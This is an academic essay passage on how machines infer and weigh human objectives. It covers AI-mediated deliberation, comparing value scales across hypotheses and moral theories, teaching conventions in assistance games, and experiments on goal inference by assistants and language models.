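Voting rules take people's preferences as they are, but members of a group can also discuss a question and change their minds. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a system built to help with such discussions. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

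Participants, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the British voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings to choose which statements the group saw. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the members also ranked.

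The experiments had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, each group saw a statement from the machine and one from a group member, not a professional mediator, whom the researchers had trained to mediate and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64–68% of cases.

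People's positions also shifted toward agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share who were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in a comparison experiment where people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase.

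Support shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. In an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, after they had a chance to object.

The machine's design separates inference from aggregation. The machine first predicts how each member will rank a statement, which is ordinary inference about hidden variables. It then combines the predictions using a voting rule, which the designers chose partly because it prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. A different rule might have selected a different statement from the same predictions.

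It is harder to say whether discussion revealed an underlying agreement or created one. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. If discussion created agreement at random, the groups should have moved in different directions, but there was some evidence that they moved in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while there was no change on Brexit.

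As with Ruth's essays, someone has to choose the procedure for deliberation before there is a result to predict. A defender of inference could argue that the deliberation revealed what people would think after a fair discussion, which a good enough model could have predicted. That may be true, but every group used the same machine and procedure, so the results don't show whether another fair procedure would have led to the same views. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements caused the shifts, but people might have reached different views if the assembly had heard expert witnesses or the machine had checked facts.

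Researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*. The Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that are part of democracy. On that view, accurately predicting the outcome of a discussion would not fully replace holding it, since people may accept a decision partly because they took part in making it. Tessler and colleagues similarly suggest that some participants may have endorsed a statement they didn't fully agree with because they thought the process was fair.

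## Comparing value across hypotheses about the objective

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much Ann's bananas should count relative to Bob's. A machine that serves only one person can face a similar problem, because each hypothesis about what she wants has its own scale of value.

Uncertainty about the weather doesn't cause this trouble. Suppose a picnic is worth 10 to a woman in sunshine and 0 in rain, and the cinema is worth 6 in any weather. With a 0.7 chance of sun, the picnic is worth 7 on average, so she should choose the picnic. If we write the same preferences as 20, 0 and 12, both averages double and the picnic is still the better choice.

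Suppose an assistant has to book her either a restaurant table or concert tickets but doesn't know whether she cares more about food or music.

| | Probability | Restaurant (a) | Concert (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1: she prefers food | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2: she prefers music | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The assistant books the restaurant. But the designer could just as well have written the music lover's 1 as a 2. The concert would then score 0.8 and beat the restaurant's 0.6.

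A utility function represents how a person ranks options and gambles. If U represents a person's ranking, so does kU + c, for any positive k and any c, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Adding c raises both options equally, so it doesn't affect which has the higher expected utility. Multiplying by k can, and the concert comes out ahead whenever k for the music hypothesis is above 1.5. But a music lover would make the same choices and accept the same gambles whatever k is, so predictions about her behaviour don't need to change.

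When the forecast is doubtful, she has to decide whether to risk a picnic, and her choices show how to weigh one possibility against another. But she already knows whether she prefers food or music, so she never has to make a similar bet about her preferences.

### Why consistent choices do not reveal the unit

How consistently she chooses might seem to show how much she cares. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a standard model in which random noise disturbs her estimate of each option's value. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then

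P(she picks b over a) = Φ((U(b) − U(a)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of one half and large positive numbers into probabilities near 1. If the concert is worth 1 more to her than the restaurant and σ is 1, she picks it 76% of the time. If it is worth 2 more and σ is 2, she also picks it 76% of the time. Her choices reveal the ratio of the difference to the noise, and nobody can tell from them whether she cares twice as much or chooses half as reliably. The β in inverse planning has the same ambiguity.

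A modeller can set σ to 1 under every hypothesis, which makes the noise the unit of value. This assumes that the person being modelled would be equally erratic whatever she wanted. If music lovers choose concerts with great care and food lovers pick restaurants in a hurry, the assistant will mistake the difference in care for a difference in how much they want their evening out. The assumption is part of the planner, and predicting her choices correctly doesn't test it.

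### Pounds or hours of sleep

A defender of the first view can reply that both hypotheses are about the same woman, so their values can be compared on one scale. Suppose she would pay £10 more for the restaurant than for the concert if she is the food lover, and £20 more for the concert if she is the music lover. These are different predictions, which we can test against evidence. If a pound matters equally to her on both hypotheses, the concert is the better choice, with a probability-weighted advantage of £8 against £6 for the restaurant.

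This reply works well for many small purchases, but it fails when the hypotheses also differ on the yardstick. Suppose the food lover would give up an hour's sleep for £10, but the music lover would want £40.

| | Probability | Value of getting her favourite, in pounds | The same value, in hours of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers food | 0.6 | 10 | 1 |
| She prefers music | 0.4 | 20 | 0.5 |
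| What the assistant books | | Concert (8 to 6) | Restaurant (0.6 to 0.2) |

Evidence could establish what each kind of person would pay or give up, but not whether to hold the value of a pound or the value of an hour fixed across them.

Uncertainty about k matters less as the evidence about θ improves. If the probability that she prefers food rises to 0.99, the concert has the higher expected value only if k is above 99. So the problem is most serious when some uncertainty about the objective is permanent, as it is on the second view.

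### Uncertainty between moral theories

Philosophers face this difficulty when they ask what someone should do if unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose treating such uncertainty like uncertainty about facts wherever the theories can be compared. One of their arguments is close to the reduction. In their example, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that counts as a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens do. She may not even know whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about which experiences matter. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

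They recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by each theory's probability.

Some simpler rules need no common unit, but they give odd results. Suppose Sophie follows her most probable theory, with 60% on utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should produce the most total well-being) and 40% on a rival. If she notices that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different versions, at 30% each, the rival becomes her most probable theory and she switches to it. She could instead pick the option most likely to be right, but that ignores the stakes. In another of their examples, Susan is 50% confident that a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One treatment is right if it doesn't matter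 and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third looks best, though Susan is certain that it isn't right. To defend choosing it, she has to compare "slightly wrong" on one theory with "extremely wrong" on another.

Such comparisons are hard even between similar theories. Prioritarianism is like utilitarianism but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose prioritarianism scores a life by the square root of its length in years, while utilitarianism uses the length itself. Saving a 16-year-old who will live nine more years is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If we treat these values as equal, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a 64-year-old who will live nine more years, the values are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian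 ones. As with pounds and sleep, the exchange rate depends on which case we hold fixed.

### Ways to set a common scale

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same difference in value between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that sort nearly everything into right and wrong. Suppose Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She gives a small probability to a theory that forbids all lies, and the rest to a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. Lockhart's rule treats the lie as being as bad under the first theory as that outcome is under the second, so it would forbid the lie even if she gave the first theory a probability of one in a hundred million.

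MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They argue that this gives theories an "equal say". For the restaurant and the concert, it restores the result of 0.6 to 0.4 whatever units the designer started with. But the result depends on which options are included. If the options also include a walk in the rain, which scores −5 for the food lover and 0 for the music lover, the variance of the food lover's scores rises sharply, even though neither would choose the walk. After rescaling, the restaurant beats the concert by only 0.38 for the food lover, while the concert beats the restaurant by 2.12 for the music lover. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences become 0.23 and 0.85, so the assistant books the concert.

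MacAskill and colleagues apply their method across all the decisions a person might face, not just the one at hand. Adding the option of a walk in the rain therefore can't reverse one evening's booking, but someone has to decide how much each possible option counts towards the variance.

They also reserve the method for theories that have no common scale. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count presumably agree about the value of a human life, which gives their theories a common scale. If an animal is worth half a person, a world with 100 people and 800 animals scores 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the other. Equalizing the variances would give a human life less value on the second theory just because that theory also counts animals.

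Two theories can agree about every choice but differ in how much is at stake. Sophie used to value her friends above strangers, and now believes that everyone counts equally. Strangers might matter as much as she thought her friends did, or her friends might matter only as much as she thought strangers did. Both views rank her options the same way, but wonder would be a fitting reaction to the first and disappointment to the second. MacAskill and colleagues call such theories amplified versions of each other. They would divide Sophie's probability between them, and they treat choiceworthiness as a real quantity, like mass.

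This comes close to the first view of human objectives, because it makes k another hidden variable. If the assistant assigns equal probability to k = 1 and k = 2, the concert scores 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and ties with the restaurant. But the woman's choices can't change those probabilities, since both values of k predict the same choices. For moral theories, MacAskill and colleagues would rely on intuitions about cases and on general arguments, as people do elsewhere in ethics. The representation claim therefore still holds, but the inference claim again needs an assumption that her behaviour doesn't test.

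*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) measures value under each theory by the desires of the person deciding. A lottery winner gives a probability of 0.4 to a theory that scores a malaria charity at 1,000 and family at 10, and 0.6 to one that scores them at 40 and 60. The charity has the higher expected score, 424 to 40. Multiplying the second theory's scores by 40 doesn't change how it ranks the options, but family now wins by 1,444 to 1,360. Makins would have the winner ask, "how much do I desire this option, supposing this theory is true?" The answers all measure the strength of one person's desires, so they are on the same scale. A theory with enormous scores then can't determine the decision unless the winner would care that much if it were true.

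The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that a supposition is a standpoint from which we judge things, and that comparing judgements from different standpoints is confused. Makins replies that people readily compare how much they would want to go to the beach on a sunny day and on a rainy one.

Strengths of desire are facts about a mind, so a world model could include them. This remedy suits someone who is unsure about her own goals, but it helps the assistant less. The woman knows whether she prefers food, and a machine without desires has no scale of its own for comparing the hypotheses. It could ask her how much a concert would matter to her if she loved music, but she might love food instead and have to imagine the answer.

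### Where the fixed function comes from

A reductionist can also reply that Yudkowsky's rewriting replaces the several candidates with one fixed function, which already includes the units. One version of this function gives the music lover's concert a value of 1 and another gives it a value of 2, and an agent with either version is coherent.

That is correct, but it leaves open who chose the version. Evidence about the woman can show whether she prefers music, but not which fixed function to use, because the agent uses that function to evaluate whatever it learns. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* separates learning a person's utility function from optimizing for it. Learning it takes only knowledge of the world, which even a machine with bad goals would have reason to acquire. Optimizing for it also takes a hardcoded procedure that uses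 the world model. The units are part of this procedure, and a designer sets them by fixing σ at 1 or by scoring every hypothesis from 0 to 1, perhaps without noticing that this is a normative assumption.

### When one number per option is not enough

A single person may have no exchange rate between her own values, like the woman who couldn't weigh political freedom against security. Benavoli and colleagues represent such a person with two or more utility functions. Suppose one job scores 6 for freedom and 2 for security, and another scores 4 and 5. Neither is better on both, so she may find them incomparable.

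If someone makes her choose anyway, she may weigh the two values differently from day to day. Suppose the weight on freedom averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She takes the freer job only when the weight is above 0.6, which happens about 16% of the time. A machine that assumes one utility function plus noise would infer that she prefers the secure job and occasionally chooses wrongly, though she has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues point out that training on human feedback usually creates this situation, because raters have to pick one answer even when they find two incomparable.

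Evidence can partly distinguish incomparability from error. A person with two incomparable values wavers between jobs only when those values conflict, and always takes a job that is better on both. In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. The method recovers only how each function ranks the options, so it gives no exchange rate between the two functions.

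A machine can then recommend one job over another only if the first is better on both scales. This rule needs no common unit, since doubling either scale doesn't change which job is better on it. But the machine often can't recommend either job. MacAskill and colleagues show that even a theory with very low probability can block a recommendation. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 0.01% to a theory on which nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. If an option must be better under every way of filling in those missing comparisons and on every common scale, then even saving a hundred lives doesn't beat curing a different person's headache. They avoid this result by again equalizing variances.

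In other cases, one value may take absolute priority. Benavoli and colleagues want obedience to a shutdown command to outrank anything a machine could gain by finishing its tasks. No finite bonus for obedience is always enough, because the number of tasks has no limit, and an infinite bonus would erase the differences between tasks. They therefore score each action with a pair of numbers and compare task value only when obedience is equal. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no amount of the lesser good can outweigh the greater. These preferences require no exchange rate between the two goods but are hard to apply under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that a literal ban on killing could stop a machine from driving to fetch coffee, since any trip might kill someone. They consider a shutdown command easier because its meaning is clear.

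### Which uses of a posterior need common units

| What the machine does | Does it need a common unit? |
|---|---|
| Reports the probability of each hypothesis, or predicts her choices | No |
| Picks the option most likely to be her favourite | No, but it ignores the stakes |
| Acts only if every hypothesis favours the action | No, but it often can't act |
| Blocks an action if a specified event is too probable | No, once people have chosen the event and the threshold |
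| Maximizes average value | Yes |
| Decides whether a costly question is worth asking | Yes |
| Picks the option with the best worst case across hypotheses | Yes, and a common zero as well |

Even the decision to ask her a question depends on the unit, because the machine has to compare the utility lost by asking with the value of a better choice. Benavoli and colleagues tie this loss to the scale of her utility function by setting it to a fraction of the value she gets from leaving things as they are. If no utility is lost by asking, the machine can ask under any choice of units, since it can always ignore the answer.

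The design claim is therefore incomplete. A Scientist AI can report probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 without units of value, but an assistance-game robot with the same posterior needs someone to supply those units before it can choose between the restaurant and the concert by average value. A guardrail doesn't need the units itself because it leaves the comparison to people, who must decide how much useful help to give up to make a particular harm less likely.

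## When people's behaviour depends on the machine

Most of the inferences so far have treated people's behaviour like rain, which doesn't depend on whether someone plans to inspect the lawn in the morning. The woman who prefers either food or music picks a restaurant or a concert for her own reasons, and the assistant learns by watching. But if she knows that the assistant is learning from her, she may choose in order to teach it. The probability of her action, given what she wants, then depends on what she expects the assistant to infer. This is a problem for the inference claim, because ordinary updating starts from a likelihood, and here the likelihood depends partly on the assistant that does the updating.

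### One action, several meanings

A shortened version of the cooking example from section 2 shows how this works. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot gives each a probability of 1/2. The meat is ready. The human moves next, then the robot, then the human again. Each move adds one ingredient or nothing, and a wrong ingredient spoils the meal.

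Suppose first that she behaves literally, choosing ingredients as though no robot were watching. If she wants a sandwich, she always adds bread. If she wants soup, which needs both bread and tomatoes, she is equally likely to start with either. A robot that sees her add bread therefore assigns a probability of 2/3 to the sandwich. It adds more bread, which spoils the meal if she wanted soup. The robot spoils the meal this way a quarter of the time.

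Someone who foresees the mistake will avoid it. If she wants soup, she starts with tomatoes, which no other dish uses, and she starts with bread only when she wants a sandwich. Once the robot expects this, it can be certain that bread means a sandwich.

Other arrangements work too. In the version that Malik and colleagues solved, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing doesn't help make the sandwich, but the robot can infer that she wants one because she would have added tomatoes for soup. In the shortened game, she could even add bread to signal that she wants soup.

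| How she behaves | Probability of soup after tomatoes | After bread | After waiting | Right meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literally: bread for a sandwich, bread or tomatoes for soup | 1 | 1/3 | Does not occur | 75% |
| Tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich | 1 | 0 | Does not occur | 100% |
| Tomatoes for soup, waiting for a sandwich | 1 | Does not occur | 0 | 100% |
| Bread for soup, waiting for a sandwich | Does not occur | 1 | 0 | 100% |

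So the same piece of bread can make the probability of soup 1/3, 0 or 1. The last three rows work equally well, as long as both players follow the same one. If she uses bread to ask for a sandwich but the robot takes it as a request for soup, she gets a sandwich with tomatoes in it.

As explained in section 2, the probability of her action in the full game depends on the robot's plan. But that plan depends on how the robot interprets her actions, and the right interpretation depends on how she responds to the plan.

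*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids this circularity by starting from literal behaviour. It begins with a person who ignores the robot, then considers a robot that expects such a person, a person who anticipates that robot, and finally a robot that expects to be taught. In the kitchen example, tomatoes end up signalling soup and bread ends up signalling a sandwich.

### Early experiments on teaching

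The paperclip example from section 1 changes in the same way once the human takes the robot's response into account. If she makes two paperclips and the robot makes 90, the total is worth 92θ. If she makes one of each item and the robot makes 50 of each, the total is worth 51 whatever θ is. So she should make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, about 0.55. After seeing two paperclips, a robot that expects this will estimate θ at 0.78 on average, compared with 0.75 if it thinks she is acting alone.

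Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a 2016 simulation. A robot moved around a grid where each square's reward depended on its distance from 3 or 10 landmarks and on the landmarks' values, θ. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone, using the rewards it had inferred.

One kind of simulated human, the expert, steered to collect as much reward as possible. The other, the teacher, gave up some reward to take a route from which the robot would learn more about θ. The robot applied the same method of inverse reinforcement learning to both humans' behaviour. On one map with two good areas, the teacher visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little from the expert about the rest of the map.

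The researchers compared the two on 500 randomly drawn values of θ. They measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ, how far its inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how far its predicted routes differed from those the true rewards implied. Teaching did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each). The robot lost the least reward when it assumed the human was moderately reliable. A robot that assumes the steering is random learns nothing from it, and if it assumes the steering is perfect, many values of θ predict the same route.

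This robot never expected to be taught, so the simulation shows that teaching can help even a machine that mistakes it for ordinary behaviour. Malik and colleagues found something similar in simulated cooking with four recipes. Human-robot pairs made the right meal more than 90% of the time on average when the human taught. When she behaved literally, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40% if she did. The robot's assumptions about her behaviour mattered less than the behaviour itself.

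Real people may not teach, though. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, knowing that one was designed to be taught and the other only to observe. The robot designed to be taught did clearly better only when there were five possible recipes, though 10 of the 12 people preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both.

If people generally teach the same way whatever machine they face, the likelihood hardly depends on the machine, and a world model could learn it from data like any other habit. That would support the first view of human objectives. But the evidence that people teach this way comes from 12 people, most with technical backgrounds, playing a game with two moves each.

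### What a machine gains and risks by expecting to be taught

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies a limit on robots that take people literally. In its example, a person and a robot each add one block to a partly built structure. The first of two possible shapes needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. A literal builder who wants the first shape always chooses the side, while one who wants the second chooses either place equally often. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is

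2b / (1 + b)

With b at 1/2 this is 2/3, as in the kitchen. With b at 0.2 it is only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the second shape. If the person had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes the second shape. So someone who wants the first shape can't get it, however rational the robot assumes her to be. But a robot that expects her to teach it becomes certain that she wants the first shape as soon as she puts her block at the side.

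It is risky for a robot to expect teaching if people don't teach. Suppose that one person in five wants the first shape, matching the robot's prior, and that everyone builds literally. A robot that takes them literally always makes the second shape and fails 20% of the time. A robot that expects teaching would never fail if everyone taught. Here, it misreads everyone who wants the second shape but happens to choose the side, so it fails 40% of the time.

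The paper acknowledges an earlier criticism that such robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, but argues that the robots also respond more to what people do, which gives people more control. That seems right for someone who knows how the robot will interpret her actions, but someone who doesn't may steer it the wrong way.

The argument also requires the teacher to act on a very small difference. When b is 0.2, a literal robot nearly always builds the second shape, so a person who wants that shape has little reason to avoid the side. She avoids it only because the robot she imagines occasionally makes mistakes. If that robot is fairly reliable (a β of 10), choosing the top is better for her by only about 0.0025, on a scale where the results run from −2 to 2. A perfectly rational person would act on this difference, but a real person might not notice it.

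The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in "action-separable" games, where it produces a separate signal for each goal and signalling carries no penalty. Many real tasks have more possible goals than convenient signals.

### Learning a convention over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers this harder case. In each round, only the human sees θ, her preference for that round. She acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. The paper compares their total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same sequence of preferences.

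It gives efficient methods that earn at least 1 − 1/e of that total, or about 63%, minus a shortfall roughly proportional to T^(3/4) over T rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which strings of the human's actions tell the assistant what to do, the shortfall falls to roughly √T, or 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds. In the method, the human makes a joint plan for both players and rarely changes it, which few people would do unaided.

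No efficient method can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best achievable result unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized methods exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The assistant can give only as many different responses as the human has signals, and finding the set of responses that satisfies the most preferences is a maximum coverage problem, which is known to be hard. It stays hard even when the designer knows exactly how common each preference is and what reward each response earns, so more evidence about the human would not remove the difficulty of finding a good convention.

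The guarantee also assumes that nothing the players do affects her later preferences. (Section 4 covered preferences that change for other reasons.) The paper proves that without this assumption the players can fall far short. Suppose she has ten possible preferences and nine signals, and each round pays 1 if the assistant matches her preference. In hindsight, some fixed convention would always have succeeded in at least 90% of rounds, by leaving out the rarest preference. But the players choose their policies separately, and in every round there is some preference that they have at most a 50% chance of communicating. If earlier play always shifts her preference to that one, the players can expect to succeed in at most half the rounds, which is less than 63% of the fixed convention's success rate (about 57% of rounds).

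A sequence like this is designed to cause the greatest possible confusion, and few people's tastes change that way. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but not success with ordinary people.

### Putting the machine's answers into the model

A defender of the reduction can reply that the machine is also part of the world, so a world model can include its outputs and how people respond to them. Bengio and colleagues design their predictor this way. They treat each released prediction as a variable, and the predictor has to learn what would happen if the system released a given number.

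They write this with "do", a notation from the study of causes for setting a variable from outside instead of finding out its value. A weather service's storm forecast is evidence that a storm is coming, but if someone hacks its website to show a storm warning, people may cancel their picnics even though the warning is no evidence of a storm. Similarly, setting a released prediction can change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past.

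A released probability q for an event y is self-consistent if the predictor would still give it after allowing for the effect of releasing it:

q = Q(y | x, do(released prediction = q))

Suppose an assistant publishes the probability that a woman will choose the restaurant tonight, and she tends to go along with it. She chooses the restaurant with probability 0.9 if the published number is above one half and 0.1 if it is below. Both 0.9 and 0.1 are then self-consistent, because publishing either one makes it the true probability. If she likes to prove the assistant wrong, the two probabilities swap and neither number is self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a marker moves right with whatever probability the system released, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every value in that range is a solution.

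When there are several solutions, the code around the predictor chooses one by explicit, auditable criteria, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. But evidence about the woman can't show whether to publish 0.9 or 0.1, because either would turn out to be accurate, and a rule about harm doesn't help if both evenings are safe. When there are no solutions, the code can release the number that comes closest to being one.

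The assistant could instead report what she would choose if it published nothing. That question has a single answer, and publishing the answer may influence her but can't make it false. The same solution doesn't work in the kitchen, because what she would do without a robot watching is the literal behaviour that made bread ambiguous. The model has to predict how she would act under each way that the robot might interpret her. If r(θ | a) is the probability the robot gives to θ after action a, the interpretation r is self-consistent when

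r(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ, do(r))

The literal interpretation fails this test if she knows the robot uses it. A robot that assigns a probability of 2/3 to a sandwich after seeing bread gives her a reason to use bread only for sandwiches, and the correct probability is then 1. The three teaching conventions in the table all pass the test.

So on this reply, the representation claim still holds, because the robot's way of interpreting people is one more variable in the model. The inference claim also holds for any given interpretation, because ordinary updating works once r is fixed. The reply leaves open which r to use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise left the choice between equally good pairs of policies to future work.

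This gap often hardly matters. People usually ask for soup by saying "soup", and a machine can learn the conventions they already use as it would any other ordinary fact. Where there is no convention yet, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* suggests that literal behaviour can make one option stand out, much as noon stands out as a time to meet. If waiting wastes time, the shared reward also favours bread over waiting as the signal for a sandwich. In an exact tie, any choice works if everyone follows it, as with which side of the road to drive on.

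The choice is harder when there are too few signals. Suppose a household robot recognizes only two gestures, and its owner wants tea on 50% of days, a blanket on 40% and her medicine on 10%. Using the gestures for tea and a blanket would satisfy her most often, but she may need the medicine far more. A perfect world model could predict what would happen under every convention, but someone would still have to decide how much the medicine matters relative to tea, which is the problem of units from the previous section.

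Later evidence may also seem to confirm whichever convention the designers chose. Bengio and colleagues allow a future training run to include the observed effects of earlier predictions as ordinary data. If the designers of a kitchen robot decide that bread means soup, its owners will learn to add bread when they want soup. A later world model trained on records from their kitchens would infer, correctly, that bread means soup.

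## Experiments that treat goals as hidden variables

The kitchen game has two possible goals, soup and a sandwich, and for years researchers solved assistance games that were hardly bigger. *AssistanceZero* used a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In 2026, other groups measured how well language models work out what someone wants. In nearly all of this work, the experimenters chose the goal, so they knew there was one right answer. The results can show how well a machine infers a definite objective, but not whether people's own objectives are definite.

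### Building a house from an unseen plan

In the new game, a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including empty air. The reward parameter θ is the finished house. Correctly placing or removing a block earns both players 1 point, and a mistake loses them 1 point.

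Ordinary trial-and-error training produced a nearly useless assistant. Most of what it built early on was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. *AssistanceZero* instead separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. From the history of the game, one neural network estimates the probability of each kind of block in each cell of the finished house and predicts the person's next action. A search program then simulates possible sequences of moves, using these predictions in place of the hidden house plan and the person's actual future actions.

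Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 that an empty cell will hold brick. Placing brick there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the probability were 0.4, placing brick would lose 0.2 points on average. The design claim suggests that a Scientist AI could report the same 0.7 without placing any brick.

The assistant learned by playing with simulated people, and the researchers compared eight planners for controlling them. Two assumed that people choose nearly the best action. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and assistants trained with these two planners helped least. The best planners combined imitation of real players with some search for better moves. The researchers chose one of these, which used 18 recorded games by five people.

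| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next move and makes it | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human helper 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones.

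This is good evidence for the representation and inference claims when the goal is a house. But the players saw the plan as a transparent blueprint over the site, so they never had to work out what they wanted. Because the researchers knew θ in every recorded game, they could also test planners against behaviour with a known objective, which removes the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong describe. The network learned to predict θ from games labelled with the correct θ, and nobody can supply such labels for what a person really wants from life.

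### Learning goals without being told them

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, do without the answers. They train a small language model to watch someone's actions and list several guesses about her goal, each with a probability q. Its score during training is

Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first sum favours plausible goals that explain the actions, and the second favours spreading the probability over several guesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, a woman may be laying the table for two or for four, and likelihood times prior is 0.06 for the first guess and 0.02 for the second. Using natural logarithms, the model scores −2.81 if it puts all its probability on the first guess and −2.67 if it splits the probability evenly. The best score, −2.53, comes from probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which are what Bayes' rule gives.

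The method needs a planner and a prior, though it needs no labels. In a simple grid world, a planning program supplies the likelihoods. In household tasks, a language model scores both how well a goal explains the actions and whether the goal makes sense, so putting an apple in the dishwasher gets a very low prior. Without that prior, the method could score well by inferring that the woman wants every object in the house moved, since this would explain whatever she picked up. The result therefore supports only the weaker form of the inference claim, in which someone first supplies such assumptions.

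In simulated household tasks, a helper using the trained model sped up the work by 19.1%, compared with 2.3% before training. Keeping only the most likely guess cut the gain to 10.3%, and dropping the second sum from the score cut it to 5.2%, because the model became overconfident too early. In a test with 12 people, the trained model sped up the work by 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash, a larger commercial model, by 23.4%, but the difference was not significant. Here too, the participants carried out tasks that the researchers had set.

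### Vague requests

People who ask a language model for help often say less than they mean. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) hid a precise task behind a vague request and let 14 models question a simulated user before answering. One user says "I need something to keep him busy" but has a particular toy excavator in mind. The researchers checked whether the model ranked the right task first among 15 candidates, which random guessing would achieve 7% of the time. On average, the models succeeded 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computing tasks. People succeeded 48% of the time.

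The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and stronger ones have come out since. The tested models were weakest at gathering evidence. The GPT-5.4 models usually committed to an answer within about two turns, though the user would have revealed more. Larger models ranked the right task higher, but their confidence wasn't consistently more accurate. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model settles on one reading of a request and keeps relying on it after the user has ruled it out.

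Dai and colleagues started with the excavator and derived the vague request from it. A real parent who says the same words may have no particular toy in mind, and may be equally happy with several of the 15. In that case, a model that picked one of those instead of the excavator would not be wrong.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty about the user from uncertainty about the world, which seems at first to count against treating goals as just another hidden variable. The paper sorts 19,022 steps in customer-service tasks by what information was missing. In 89.1% of them, the missing information was a fact about the world, such as whether a ticket could be changed, and in 10.9% it was something about what the customer wanted.

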